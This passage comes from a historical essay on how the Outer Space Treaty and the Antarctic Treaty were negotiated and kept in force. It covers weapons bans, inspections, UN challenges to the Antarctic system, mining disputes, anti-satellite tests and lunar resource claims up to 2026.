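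The two governments announced agreement on 8 December, less than six months after submitting their drafts. The earlier resolutions had saved them a lot of work. Dembling writes that the first three articles came almost entirely from the Soviet draft and caused little argument, because they largely repeated the 1963 declaration. The delegates also wanted "maximum results in a minimum time", so they gave the rescue of astronauts and liability for accidents only brief general articles and left the details for separate treaties, which the subcommittee had been discussing for years. Neither superpower pressed for an article on settling disputes, because earlier sessions had shown they could not agree on one.

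### Freedom, ownership and private companies

Article I lets every state explore and use space, and gives free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It also calls exploration "the province of all mankind" and requires states to carry it out for the benefit of all countries. That duty is vague compared with the definite right to explore and use space. The article does not set any country's share of the benefits, and a country without rockets could not use it to demand a place on another country's rocket.

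Article II bars any state from acquiring sovereignty over space, the Moon or any other celestial body, a rule known as *non-appropriation*. This also protects the access that Article I promises, since a government that cannot own a crater has no right to keep others out of it. A state still owns the things it sends there, so the United States would own a laboratory it sent to the Moon, but nobody would own the ground under it. Article II does not mention minerals, so governments could later disagree over whether someone who digs up lunar ore may keep it.

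Article VI prevents governments from using companies to get around these rules. *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (The Space Review, 2017) recounts that an earlier Soviet draft would have reserved space for states "solely and exclusively". The final text keeps the compromise of 1963, which allows companies to operate in space but makes their governments responsible for them. A government must authorize a company's activities and supervise them continuously. If an American company put a nuclear device in orbit, the United States would be responsible for the breach even if no official had known of the plan.

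International organizations were harder to cover in the treaty. The Soviet Union refused to give them the same status as sovereign states but insisted that they be held responsible for what they do in space. The treaty makes both an organization and its member states responsible for the organization's activities there.

### Orbit and the Moon under Article IV

The first paragraph of Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the earth, install them on celestial bodies, or station them elsewhere in space. The second reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. Because the second paragraph does not cover orbit, armed forces may operate there as long as they do not place weapons of mass destruction in it.

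| Case | Allowed by Article IV? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear missile crosses space on its way to a target | Yes | The warhead does not enter orbit, and nobody has stationed it in space. |
| A spy satellite photographs missile bases | Yes | It carries no banned weapon, and the rule on peaceful purposes does not cover orbit. |
| An interceptor with an ordinary explosive waits in orbit | Yes | It is a weapon, but not one of mass destruction. |
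| A nuclear weapon waits in orbit | No | The first paragraph bans it, even for defence. |
| A soldier works at a laboratory on the Moon | Yes, if the work is peaceful | The second paragraph allows military personnel but not military bases. |

Article IV allows the missile's flight but does not make the attack lawful, because Article III applies the UN Charter in space, including its limits on the use of force. Likewise, a state may put the interceptor in orbit but may not use it freely against another country's satellite. American officials had noticed that the 1963 resolution left out conventional weapons, and they preferred not to draw attention to the omission.

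The treaty does not define where outer space begins. According to the State Department, Goldberg reported on 30 November that the subcommittee was still working on the definition. This did not matter much for missiles, because the test in Article IV is whether a weapon is in orbit or stationed in space, not how high it has flown. It was less clear whether the wording covered the Soviet rocket designed to carry a warhead only part of the way round the earth.

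The fourth case came up in Washington in June 1967, when the *New York Times* reported an alleged Pentagon plan for nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit. Internally, State Department officials held that such defences would break the treaty. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, the officials reasoned that nobody could tell a defensive nuclear weapon in orbit from an offensive one.

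The lunar laboratory would raise harder questions if the soldier brought equipment. A tractor painted in army colours is acceptable if the expedition needs it. Dembling thinks a weapon or other military item would be unlawful unless the state that brought it could show that it served only peaceful exploration.

Some delegates wanted the peaceful-purposes rule to cover all of space. At the end of the Geneva session, the delegate of the United Arab Republic regretted that the subcommittee had been unable to write this into the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966). The superpowers had little reason to agree, because both had spy satellites in orbit and a rule against all military use would have reopened the argument over them that Moscow had just dropped.

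### Visiting a lunar base

The American draft of the article on visits, based on the Antarctic Treaty, would have opened all areas and stations on celestial bodies "at all times". The Soviet Union accepted the principle, but wanted the two governments to agree on a date before each visit. It argued that an unexpected visit could endanger astronauts or interrupt their work. The concern had some basis, since a spacecraft landing nearby could damage the equipment a lunar crew would depend on for air.

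Goldberg thought requiring prior agreement would amount to a veto. He was also wary of the Soviet demand for "reciprocity", because Moscow might use it to refuse visitors from any country that had not opened its own base. He accepted the word on a narrower reading. A state could visit another's base even if the other had never asked to visit in return, but a state that refused visitors could expect to be refused in turn.

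Japan and Italy suggested ways to meet the safety objection. The United States then drafted a compromise, which Article XII follows. Under the article, visitors must give reasonable notice so that the governments can consult and take precautions.

| | Antarctica, Article VII | Celestial bodies, Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Who may visit | Observers named by a consultative party | Representatives of any party, on a basis of reciprocity |
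| When | At any time | After reasonable advance notice |
| What is open | Stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft at unloading points | Stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles |
| Looking from above | A right to observe from the air anywhere | No specific right |

The Press' *Russian Demand On Space Shots* (1966) reported the American change as the end of Washington's insistence on open access. That slightly overstated the change, because Article XII still gives a right to visit, and a host cannot refuse simply because it does not want visitors. Goldberg told the State Department that any attempt to use the conditions to avoid inspection would be obvious. Notice gives a host time to hide a small device, but a whole missile site would be difficult to move.

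When NASA considered how it might carry out such a visit, it expected that its astronauts could land only near the Moon's equator, within hundreds of feet of a target, and walk up to half a mile from their craft. Photographs from lunar orbit looked more useful, since they could cover any part of the surface and show details about a foot across.

Article XII allows inspection only on celestial bodies, so nobody has a right to enter a satellite in orbit or inspect one before launch. Neither superpower asked for such a right. According to The Space Review, American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. In 1960 Eisenhower had proposed that the UN verify every launch, but by 1966 the United States opposed that kind of inspection for its satellites.

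### The Joint Chiefs, the Senate and entry into force

The binding orbital ban created a problem for the Pentagon that the 1963 resolution had not. In September 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but were seriously concerned that the United States could not yet "verify the presence of weapons of mass destruction in orbit", and they wanted more work on the problem. The Space Review suggests that they may also have been arguing for military space projects such as the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a planned air force station.

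The administration said publicly that it could check compliance well enough to protect national security. A paper dated 28 December gave much the same reason as Jerome Wiesner had in 1963, that a force large enough to matter would be very hard to hide.

In February 1967, officials wrote a franker memorandum to prepare for questions from Congress. They were very confident that they could detect a launch and track a satellite in a low orbit. They were less sure that they could work out what was inside it, and admitted that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The Defense Department pointed out that the two-man Gemini spacecraft had already met other craft in orbit, and suggested using its own planned laboratory for inspections. NASA was less keen and warned that a suspicious satellite might contain a booby trap.

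Government lawyers argued that the treaty allowed this kind of close visual inspection. They said that it did not interfere harmfully with anyone's peaceful activities, and that a nuclear bomb in orbit was not a peaceful activity anyway. The same argument would have let Soviet spacecraft approach American satellites.

Danagoulian (2025) writes that the treaty has always lacked robust means of checking for nuclear weapons in space, the weakness that had worried the Joint Chiefs.

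The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on 7 and 13 March and 12 April 1967 and reported in favour of the treaty. The Senate approved it on 25 April by 88 votes to none, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, although Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 72* records the vote as 88 to 1. Twenty-one senators had voted against the Antarctic Treaty, but this time nobody could argue that the United States was giving up land its explorers had visited.

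The Outer Space Treaty took effect on 10 October 1967, once five governments had ratified it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The Antarctic Treaty had required ratification by all twelve signatories, but in space the two countries that could launch people and large payloads mattered far more than the others. A party may also withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, whereas the Antarctic founders had bound themselves for at least thirty years.

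## Answering the states left out of the Antarctic Treaty

Every party to the Outer Space Treaty has the same legal rights, whether or not it has rockets. Under the Antarctic Treaty, the original twelve members have permanent votes, while any later member has to pay for substantial research to get a vote. India objected to a settlement limited to a few states before the twelve had agreed on the treaty. Malaysia revived the objection in 1982 and kept the subject before the UN for more than twenty years.

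A treaty normally binds only the states that join it. But in Article X, the twelve signatories promised to make appropriate efforts to see that "no one", including people and governments outside the treaty, acts against its principles in Antarctica. The UN had 82 members in 1959, so 70 of them had no part in writing rules that the twelve meant everyone to follow.

### India's two attempts at the UN

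On 17 February 1956 India asked the UN to put "The Question of Antarctica" on the General Assembly's agenda for that autumn. India had never worked in Antarctica, and the request caused some bewilderment. On 1 March the Foreign Secretary told Indian embassies to say that India took no side between rival claims to Antarctica. India feared, he wrote, that the continent might become "a field for international war", and that atomic explosions there might damage the climate of the whole world (Wilson Center, *Telegram, from Foreign Secretary to Indian Embassies, 'The Question of Antarctica'*, 1956).

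Chile replied that the UN Charter forbids the organization to intervene in a state's domestic affairs. It regarded its Antarctic sector as Chilean territory, so it would not let the Assembly discuss the sector's legal status, according to another document in the Wilson Center archive. The Santiago newspaper *El Mercurio* attacked India for proposing a UN trusteeship, although India's instructions to its embassies did not mention one. Argentina was worried about the Falkland Islands. An official named Castineiras told an Indian diplomat that the islands always came up in international discussions of this kind, according to a telegram in the Wilson Center collection.

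The twenty Latin American countries, about a quarter of the UN's members, agreed to oppose India's agenda item on Antarctica. Britain, Australia and New Zealand also wanted India to drop it. In September India changed the title to "Peaceful Utilization of Antarctica", but that did not win over its opponents. India withdrew the item on 14 November, two days after the session opened, saying that it did not want to add to international controversy. By then the Assembly was busy with the invasions of Egypt and Hungary.

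India tried again on 15 July 1958, after the United States had invited eleven governments to a conference. Its memorandum, in the United Nations' *The Question of Antarctica* (1958), asked all states to agree to use the continent only for peaceful purposes and to keep existing tensions out of it. It added that no country would have to renounce its claims. Dutt (1959), in *Telegram from Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to the India Embassy*, argued that research during the International Geophysical Year could not be the only test of a direct interest, because Antarctica might affect vast areas of the world. (The archive dates this telegram July 1959. Dutt mentions only the 1956 attempt as a precedent, so he more likely sent it in July 1958.)

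India withdrew this item too, before the Assembly settled its agenda. The following summer, *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Antarctica* (Dutt, 1959) advised against a third attempt because it would needlessly antagonize Chile and Argentina.

The treaty that the twelve states signed that December gave India most of what it had asked for. But it was not a decision by "the world community as a whole", the only kind India had considered adequate in its memorandum.

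The Chilean historian Mario Barros thought that alarm at India's first proposal had pushed the governments with Antarctic interests closer together. This is especially plausible for Argentina and Chile. Both distrusted any conference on Antarctica, but a debate among some eighty governments would have been worse for them than private talks among twelve. The Soviet stations gave the same governments another reason to settle, so the effect of India's proposal is hard to isolate.

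### Malaysia and the common heritage of mankind

Mahathir bin Mohamad, the Malaysian prime minister, took up the objection in a speech to the United Nations in September 1982. He argued that uninhabited lands, like the seabed, belonged to the international community, and that the claimants should either hand them over to the UN or act as trustees for everyone else. Governments had just finished the Law of the Sea Convention, and in June the fourteen consultative parties had begun negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica, which would determine who could extract any oil under the ice.

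Mahathir was applying the principle of the *common heritage of mankind*, under which no state may own an area or its resources. An international body manages them and shares out the benefits, with particular regard for poor countries. The General Assembly had declared the deep seabed common heritage in 1970, and the Moon Agreement of 1979 did the same for the Moon's resources.

Nobody lived in Antarctica and no claimant had really occupied its sector, so the continent looked like a good candidate for the principle. But the seabed rule covered only the area "beyond national jurisdiction", and seven governments claimed jurisdiction over parts of Antarctica. Applying the principle in full would have made them surrender the claims that Article IV had let them keep, and the superpowers would have lost their bases of claim. That would have reopened the dispute that the treaty had postponed.

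Malaysia's diplomats asked for much less than their prime minister had. Along with Antigua and Barbuda, they wanted a debate and a study. In October 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* reported that Malaysia and most other developing countries were not calling Antarctica common heritage.

The debate opened on 28 November 1983. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983), Jacobs, the delegate of Antigua and Barbuda, objected that 14 governments were managing a tenth of the world's land as they saw fit, while the UN had 157 members. (There were 16 by then, since India and Brazil had gained votes in September.) The consultative parties had met twelve times behind closed doors and adopted about 130 recommendations, on subjects from mining to a commemorative postage stamp. Jacobs also demanded the expulsion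 of South Africa. He said he did not want to tear up the treaty and that its members' experience would be useful to a wider group.

The Assembly agreed without a vote to ask the Secretary-General for a study.

### Votes without opponents

Agreement lasted two years. In 1985 the critics wanted the UN to expand the study and obtain information about the mining talks. Mansfield, New Zealand's delegate, told the First Committee that the treaty parties had always been willing to discuss Antarctica but were concerned about the critics' real aim (United Nations, 1985). In a separate United Nations record, another defender of the treaty listed the charges against it, including secrecy, closed access, two classes of membership and the claims to sovereignty.

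Australia, which chaired the treaty parties' group, withdrew its own draft resolution, saying the critics had broken the tradition of consensus. *Vote declined* (The Press, 1985) reported that the parties then did not take part in the voting. According to *Antarctica at the United Nations, 1985* (1986), the Assembly adopted three resolutions that December, one each on the study, the mining talks and South Africa.

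Members voted 96 to none on the study, with 11 abstentions and 52 members not voting, according to the United Nations' *Question of Antarctica* (1985). In another vote, 92 members affirmed that all states should share equitably in managing Antarctica and in the benefits of exploiting it. NZPA-Reuter's *All should benefit from Ice—U.N* reported that the United States and the Soviet Union answered "not participating" when the clerk called their names.

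Voting no would have meant accepting that the Assembly had a legitimate role in deciding these questions, and on South Africa it would have looked like support for apartheid. The resolutions could not bind the treaty parties anyway, but a majority of this size made it hard for them to argue that only a few disgruntled states were complaining.

In November 1987 the UN General Assembly voted 122 to none, with 9 abstentions, to appeal for South Africa's exclusion from the treaty's consultative meetings, according to the United Nations' *Question of Antarctica* (1987). A second resolution, calling on the treaty parties to invite the Secretary-General to their meetings, got only 100 votes. The 22 extra votes for the first resolution suggest that some governments would accept the treaty but not South Africa's seat at its meetings. According to *No consensus on Antarctica*, 24 delegations announced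 that they were not taking part in the vote on South Africa.

South Africa remained a party to the treaty, which has no procedure for expelling members. The parties could also argue that expulsion would free South Africa from the weapons ban and from inspection, much as leaving out the Soviet Union in 1959 would have freed it from both. Jacobs had called it hypocritical for the Soviet Union to condemn apartheid and then discuss Antarctica with South Africa.

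### Opening the club

The treaty parties made their first concessions before the 1983 debate began. On 12 September 1983 they admitted India and Brazil as consultative parties. India had joined the treaty only a few weeks earlier, and both countries had sent expeditions but had no permanent station. Poland had waited sixteen years and built a station before gaining the same status. That same month the consultative parties let members without a vote watch their regular meeting for the first time. Over the next few years they released more of their documents and began inviting international organizations.

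The timing suggests that Malaysia's campaign hurried the treaty's members into admitting India. India's first expedition had landed in January 1982, before Mahathir's speech, so India would probably have qualified at some point anyway. Admitting it quickly took the largest developing country with a grievance out of the opposition. China got a vote in 1985. The United Nations' *Question of Antarctica* names 24 sponsors of a draft resolution in 1989. Thirteen were African states, and none of the 24 had a vote under the treaty.

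Beck (2017), in *Antarctica and the United Nations*, concludes that the UN debates merely reaffirmed the treaty system. He is right that the UN never gained a share in running Antarctica, but he understates the campaign's effect on how the treaty parties worked. They had held closed meetings for two decades and began to open them when the General Assembly was about to ask why they were closed.

### The mining convention and the 1991 protocol

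UN pressure had much less to do with the largest change of the period. In Wellington in June 1988, after six years of talks, the treaty parties adopted a convention on Antarctic mining. It barred mining unless a commission first agreed by consensus to open an area. A smaller committee would then judge each project against environmental standards. Environmental groups thought that writing rules for mining would encourage it, and campaigned for a "world park" instead. Greenpeace had run its own Antarctic base since 1987.

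Two accidents helped their case. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground near an American station and leaked fuel. In March the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. In France, the explorer Jacques Cousteau was collecting signatures against the convention. In May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced his country would not sign, and France soon took the same position. The convention could not take effect unless every claimant joined, so either country's refusal was enough to stop it.

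Australia had motives besides the environment. The convention did not guarantee it any royalties from mining in the sector it claimed, and Australian mining companies did not need new competitors. Hawke also faced an election in which green voters mattered.

The parties then negotiated a replacement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection, which they signed in Madrid in October 1991. It requires governments to assess the environmental effects of their planned activities in Antarctica and bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date. From 2048 any consultative party can call for a review conference, but the parties cannot lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in place.

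In 1985 most of the Assembly voted to share the benefits of exploitation rather than forbid it. Two more years of resolutions did not stop the parties from finishing the convention. The Assembly backed a ban on mining only in December 1989, seven months after Hawke's announcement. This sequence suggests that the campaigners and the two governments were the main cause of the ban. Malaysia's campaign may have made a ban more attractive, since nobody could accuse the parties of dividing up minerals they had agreed to leave in the ground.

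### Twelve founders or eighty-two

A larger founding conference was not a realistic option in 1959. Chile had refused to let the Assembly discuss its sector, and Argentina was little more willing. A treaty without them would have left the dispute over the peninsula unchanged. The twelve governments also ran nearly all the stations, so it was their conduct that the rules had to change. They were already slow to agree among themselves, and countries with no stations would have had little to lose by holding out for concessions on other subjects.

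Some defenders went further and saw any UN role as a danger. The Heritage Foundation's *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling* argued that a UN regime would threaten the environment and the sensible development of minerals. The treaty parties themselves later gave up mineral development.

Critics of the treaty object first to the privileges its founders gave themselves, above all their permanent votes. Other states had to qualify by doing research in Antarctica, which favoured rich countries and encouraged some governments to build stations just to gain a vote. Several crowded their stations onto King George Island because it is relatively easy to reach, and there they repeated one another's work and disturbed the ground they had come to study.

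Critics could also point out that the founders' task had changed. In 1959 the twelve mostly gave up things they might have wanted to do in Antarctica, such as building military bases, testing weapons and making new claims. A country with no presence there lost little by this and gained some safety. By 1982 the consultative parties were writing rules for extracting minerals, and a country excluded from the talks stood to lose its share. Agreeing not to fight over a continent does not give a group the right to divide what lies under it. This was the critics' best argument, and the mining ban took away most of its force, although the two classes of membership remained.

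### From critic to member

The annual debate continued after Madrid. Beck (1994), in *The United Nations and Antarctica 1993*, still found controversy in the eleventh consecutive debate. South Africa's first democratic election, in 1994, ended the argument over its seat. Beck (2004), in *Twenty years on*, writes that consensus returned in the mid-1990s as more governments came to see merit in the treaty system, although Malaysia continued to criticise it. From 1996 the Assembly discussed Antarctica only every three years.

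Meanwhile, Malaysia was becoming interested in Antarctic science. Australia and New Zealand took Malaysian researchers to Antarctica as guests, and Mahathir visited the Antarctic Peninsula in the summer of 2001–02. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Malaysia attends Treaty meeting* reports that a Malaysian representative then observed a treaty meeting for the first time, in Poland. According to *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*, Mahathir recommended in 2004, a year after he retired, that Malaysia join the treaty. The paper traces the country's policy to domestic politics as well as foreign interests.

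In 2005, Malaysia's delegation to the UN proposed the amendments that took Antarctica off the General Assembly's schedule. Beck (2006), in *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005*, notes that the Assembly adopted the amended text without a vote. The Assembly formally kept the subject open, but set no date for returning to it and asked for no more reports.

Malaysia's cabinet decided to join the treaty in August 2011. The treaty had never forbidden non-members to send expeditions, though Asian Scientist's *Malaysia To Accede To 1959 Antarctic Treaty & Madrid Protocol* (2011) said that Malaysia could now send its own. That autumn Malaysia became the 49th party, without a vote in the treaty's decisions, though The Star's *Malaysia accedes to Antarctic Treaty Pact* (2011) said that Malaysians would now have a part in them.

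## Keeping the rules in force since 1961

Since 1961 no government appears to have reported finding a military base or a nuclear weapon in Antarctica, and none has accused another of keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments had little wish to break some of the rules. A better test is whether a government obeyed a rule when it had a reason to break it. Governments have also done things that neither treaty covered, such as blowing up satellites, without breaking either one.

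The Antarctic Treaty had 58 parties in 2026, 29 of them with a vote, according to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's summary of that year's treaty meeting in Hiroshima, *第48回南極条約協議国会議（ATCM48）の結果概要について* (2026). The Outer Space Treaty has close to 120 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India. Iran, which launches its own satellites, has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

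### The claims freeze and the Falklands War

Argentina, Britain and Chile still wanted the same land, which tested the treaty's freeze on claims. In January 1978 an Argentine woman gave birth at her country's Esperanza base, where the government had begun to settle families. Chile settled families at one of its own bases in 1984. Article IV doesn't forbid such settlement, but it stops it from strengthening a claim. No state has announced a new claim since the treaty took effect.

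On 2 April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and Britain retook them in June. Both countries had stations on the Antarctic Peninsula, but all the fighting took place north of 60° South. Delegates from both countries attended talks on Antarctic mining in Wellington that June.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since neither side needed an Antarctic station to win the Falklands. Southern Thule, an island about 60 km north of the treaty's boundary, provides better evidence. Argentina had put a station there in 1976 without British consent, and British forces took its surrender on 20 June 1982. Britain left the Argentine stations south of the boundary alone, although it considered that land British too, and under the treaty those stations could not weaken its claim.

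### What sixty inspections found

CSIS, using the treaty secretariat's figures, reported that governments had carried out 60 inspections by March 2024. New Zealand made the first, in 1963, at two American stations. Britain has inspected the most sites, 138, in only eight inspections. China has made two inspections, and Russia joined the United States for two in 2012. Countries with territorial claims mostly inspect the land they claim, and Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else.

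The American inspectors who visited Italian, South Korean and Chinese stations in 2020 found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. They found military personnel, which the treaty allows, at the Italian and South Korean stations. They also urged China to finish an environmental evaluation of the station it was building, and China did so the next year.

In January 2026 an American team made an unannounced visit to Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, on the coast of East Antarctica. In *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, Muntean (2026) took the visit as a sign that the Trump administration would stick with the treaty. In Hiroshima that May, the other governments welcomed the team's report.

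Governments rarely inspect many of the facilities, though, and have never inspected some, according to *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026). Inspectors also give most stations advance notice, for safety. In 2020 the first station inspected had about 36 hours' warning, enough time to put away documents but not to hide a missile battery.

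The weapons ban has probably held mainly because nobody wanted to break it. Missiles at home and in submarines could already reach their targets, and a missile battery in Antarctica would have been expensive to supply and easy to find. Inspections would still have helped by reassuring each government that its rivals had not started placing weapons there.

Governments have clearly broken one rule, which requires them to give advance notice of what they bring to Antarctica. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 voting members had filed an annual report in each of the ten years to 2023. China filed none from 2017 to 2022. Hardly any government reports its military personnel and equipment, although Article VII requires it. Because so many governments break the rule, few can credibly criticize others for doing so.

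The Hiroshima meeting adopted a resolution asking governments to use the reporting system more. The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026) objected that the resolution only restated what governments already had to do.

### Satellite stations on the ice

A satellite navigation system needs receivers on the ground at precisely known positions. Engineers compare the satellites' signals with those positions to correct errors, which improves accuracy for both tractors and missiles. According to The Soufan Center's *A Geopolitical Blindspot* (2026), the Pentagon reported in 2022 that four Chinese stations in Antarctica could be used this way for BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS. China opened a fifth station, Qinling, in February 2024. Analysts think its planned satellite ground station could intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand,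 and data from rockets launched there.

None of this is clearly a breach. Under Article I, whether equipment is allowed depends on its use, and an inspector can look at an antenna without learning who receives the data. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do* notes that no international body has to approve a new station. Other countries have such equipment, and CSIS wants American officials to also review what Antarctic stations hold for GPS and the Russian and European systems. In 1959 nobody had a working navigation satellite, so the drafters had no reason to write a rule about receivers.

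### Canada, Belarus and the krill

Belarus asked to become a voting member of the Antarctic Treaty in 2019 and Canada asked in 2021, but neither request has been granted. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) describes how the two requests became tied together. Belarus supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine is a voting member. Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research, since it has no dedicated infrastructure in Antarctica. Opposition to one country made opposition to the other more likely.

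This is linkage, which the 1959 negotiators had mostly avoided. In 2024 the meeting's official report gave "current political circumstances" as a reason for not agreeing on Belarus. Ferrada considers this the first open admission of its kind. In Hiroshima, Japan asked the members to judge each country on its merits. They did not agree on either country, or on Türkiye, which had strong support. By contrast, India got its vote within weeks of joining in 1983.

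The dispute over fishing has lasted longer. In 1980 the treaty parties adopted a separate convention on marine life, with its own commission, CCAMLR, which also decides by consensus. It has 26 member countries plus the European Union. In 2009 it committed to a system of protected areas across the Southern Ocean. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that the commission has created only two, and that in October 2026 it failed to add one for the tenth year running. Russia and China vetoed proposals for new areas in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025).

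There was a little movement in 2026. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), a release from the campaign group Antarctica2030, reports that China introduced its own plan for a protected area and that key members will hold extra talks before the 2027 meeting. Campaigners have an incentive to sound hopeful, however. Walters (2026), in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, links the Chinese plan to an attempt to rewrite the commission's conservation rules in a way Moscow also favours.

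Because the members decide by consensus, one objector can keep a permanent rule in force or end a temporary one by blocking its renewal. The fishery for krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, has had both kinds of rule. The limit on the total catch in the main fishing area is 620,000 tonnes a year, and it stays until everyone agrees to change it. A second rule, which spread the catch over several smaller areas, needed renewal and lapsed in 2024 when the members could not agree. The fleet then reached the total early, and the fishery had to close before the end of the 2025 season, for the first time, according to Marine Technology News (2025). *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that it closed early again on 12 August 2026.

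### The Soviet fractional orbital missile

On 3 November 1967, 24 days after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a *fractional orbital bombardment system*. This was the part-orbit missile that Soviet engineers had worked on since 1962. A braking rocket would bring its warhead down before it completed one orbit.

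McNamara said this did not break the treaty. He argued that a warhead that came down before finishing an orbit had not been placed in orbit, and that there was no sign the test flights carried nuclear weapons.

The second point was strong, because the treaty does not ban tests of an empty vehicle. The first was open to question, because the vehicle would have kept circling the earth without its braking rocket, so it was in orbit in the ordinary sense of the word.

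Washington had good reasons for reading the treaty generously. An accusation in the treaty's first month might have wrecked it, and President Johnson wanted talks on limiting missiles. The Pentagon also thought the weapon was poor because it was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead. New radars would soon restore much of the warning time lost to the southern route.

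The Soviet Union had 18 launchers for these missiles by the early 1970s and retired the last in 1983. By then a separate agreement, the 1979 SALT II treaty between the two superpowers, had banned fractional orbital missiles by name. The United States never ratified it, but both governments largely kept to its limits for some years. China was never a party to the treaty. According to American officials, China tested a vehicle in 2021 that flew most of the way round the world before releasing a glider.

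### Destroying satellites

The Soviet Union began testing anti-satellite weapons in 1968, using interceptors that chased their targets in orbit. Later tests mostly used non-nuclear missiles launched from the ground or from an aircraft.

| Date | Country | Approximate height | Fragments large enough to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | 530 km | About 285 |
| January 2007 | China | 865 km | More than 3,000 |
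| February 2008 | United States | 250 km | About 170 |
| March 2019 | India | 280 km | About 130 |
| November 2021 | Russia | 480 km | More than 1,500 |

Fragments from the low-altitude tests soon fell into the atmosphere, but much of the Chinese debris will stay in orbit for decades. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their docked spacecraft.

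The ban on weapons of mass destruction does not cover any of these tests. The closest rule is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a government to consult others before going ahead with plans that it has reason to believe could cause them harmful interference. China consulted nobody before its 2007 test, and apparently no government formally invoked the article against it.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct any more destructive anti-satellite tests with missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do the same. Russia and China voted against the resolution, which is not binding.

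### The Russian nuclear allegation and American interceptors

In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which officials described as nuclear. Russia had not yet deployed it. President Vladimir Putin denied planning to put nuclear weapons in space. American officials later pointed to Kosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit with heavy radiation. They thought Russia was using it to test parts for a bomb, though they did not say it carried one. Russia said the satellite was testing how equipment stood up to radiation.

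The United States and Japan took the matter to the Security Council. Their draft resolution repeated the duty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and called on governments not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. On 24 April 2024 thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia objected that the draft covered only weapons of mass destruction. Russia's own draft, against any weapon in space, failed in May with seven votes for and seven against.

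The veto didn't change Russia's obligations, because in 1967 Russia had accepted the ban on placing such weapons in orbit. But the treaty doesn't forbid a government to design such a weapon or build it on the ground. If the American account is right, Russia would break the treaty only by launching the weapon.

This is a harder test than any in the 1960s, when neither superpower much wanted bombs in orbit. American forces and their allies now depend on thousands of satellites in low orbits, which another explosion like Starfish Prime could ruin. Russia has far fewer satellites to lose, so it now has a reason to put a bomb in orbit, which it lacked when it signed.

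American plans raise a different problem. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, that would include space-based interceptors. These would have to hit a missile within a few minutes of launch, so a useful system would need a great many in low orbit. The Space Force awarded the first prototype contracts in November 2025.

The Outer Space Treaty allows interceptors without nuclear warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1972, banned them until the United States left it in 2002.

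### Who may keep what they dig up on the Moon

No state has claimed the Moon, but for most of the period none could have used it. The one challenge to the principle of non-appropriation came in 1976, when a group of equatorial countries, led by Colombia, declared that the orbit directly above them, where communications satellites appear to stand still, was part of their territory. Other governments went on using the orbit, and the rule held, partly because the claimants could not enforce their claim.

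The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to settle who may keep lunar minerals, a question the Outer Space Treaty had left open. It requires its members to set up an international regime for mining once mining is about to become feasible. It has 17 parties, after Saudi Arabia withdrew, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

The United States instead passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they extract in space. In 2020 it and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles, and more than 60 countries had signed by early 2026. The signatories hold that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. They may also announce "safety zones" around their operations and ask others to coordinate before entering. Russia and China have not signed and are planning a lunar station of their own.

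Critics fear that a safety zone could in effect become territory if whoever set it up kept it in place for decades. Under the accords, such zones must be temporary and respect free access, but nobody has tested these limits yet. Companies are already selling what they hope to mine. The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty* cites a contract worth up to $300 million for lunar helium-3, a gas used in extreme refrigeration. COPUOS's working group on space resources is due to finish in 2027.

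### Whether regular meetings made the difference

The Hiroshima meeting was the 48th of its kind. Governments have used these meetings to take up subjects that the 1959 treaty left out, including wildlife, seals, fishing and mining. The Outer Space Treaty has no meeting of its parties. COPUOS can draft further agreements, but each state then decides whether to join them.

Minerals offer the closest comparison, because both groups of states agreed on a text that important members then rejected. COPUOS adopted the Moon Agreement by consensus, but the space powers did not join it. When Australia and France rejected the Antarctic mining convention, the treaty parties were already due to meet again, and by 1991 they had replaced it with a ban. COPUOS also kept meeting, but took about four decades to resume serious work on lunar resources.

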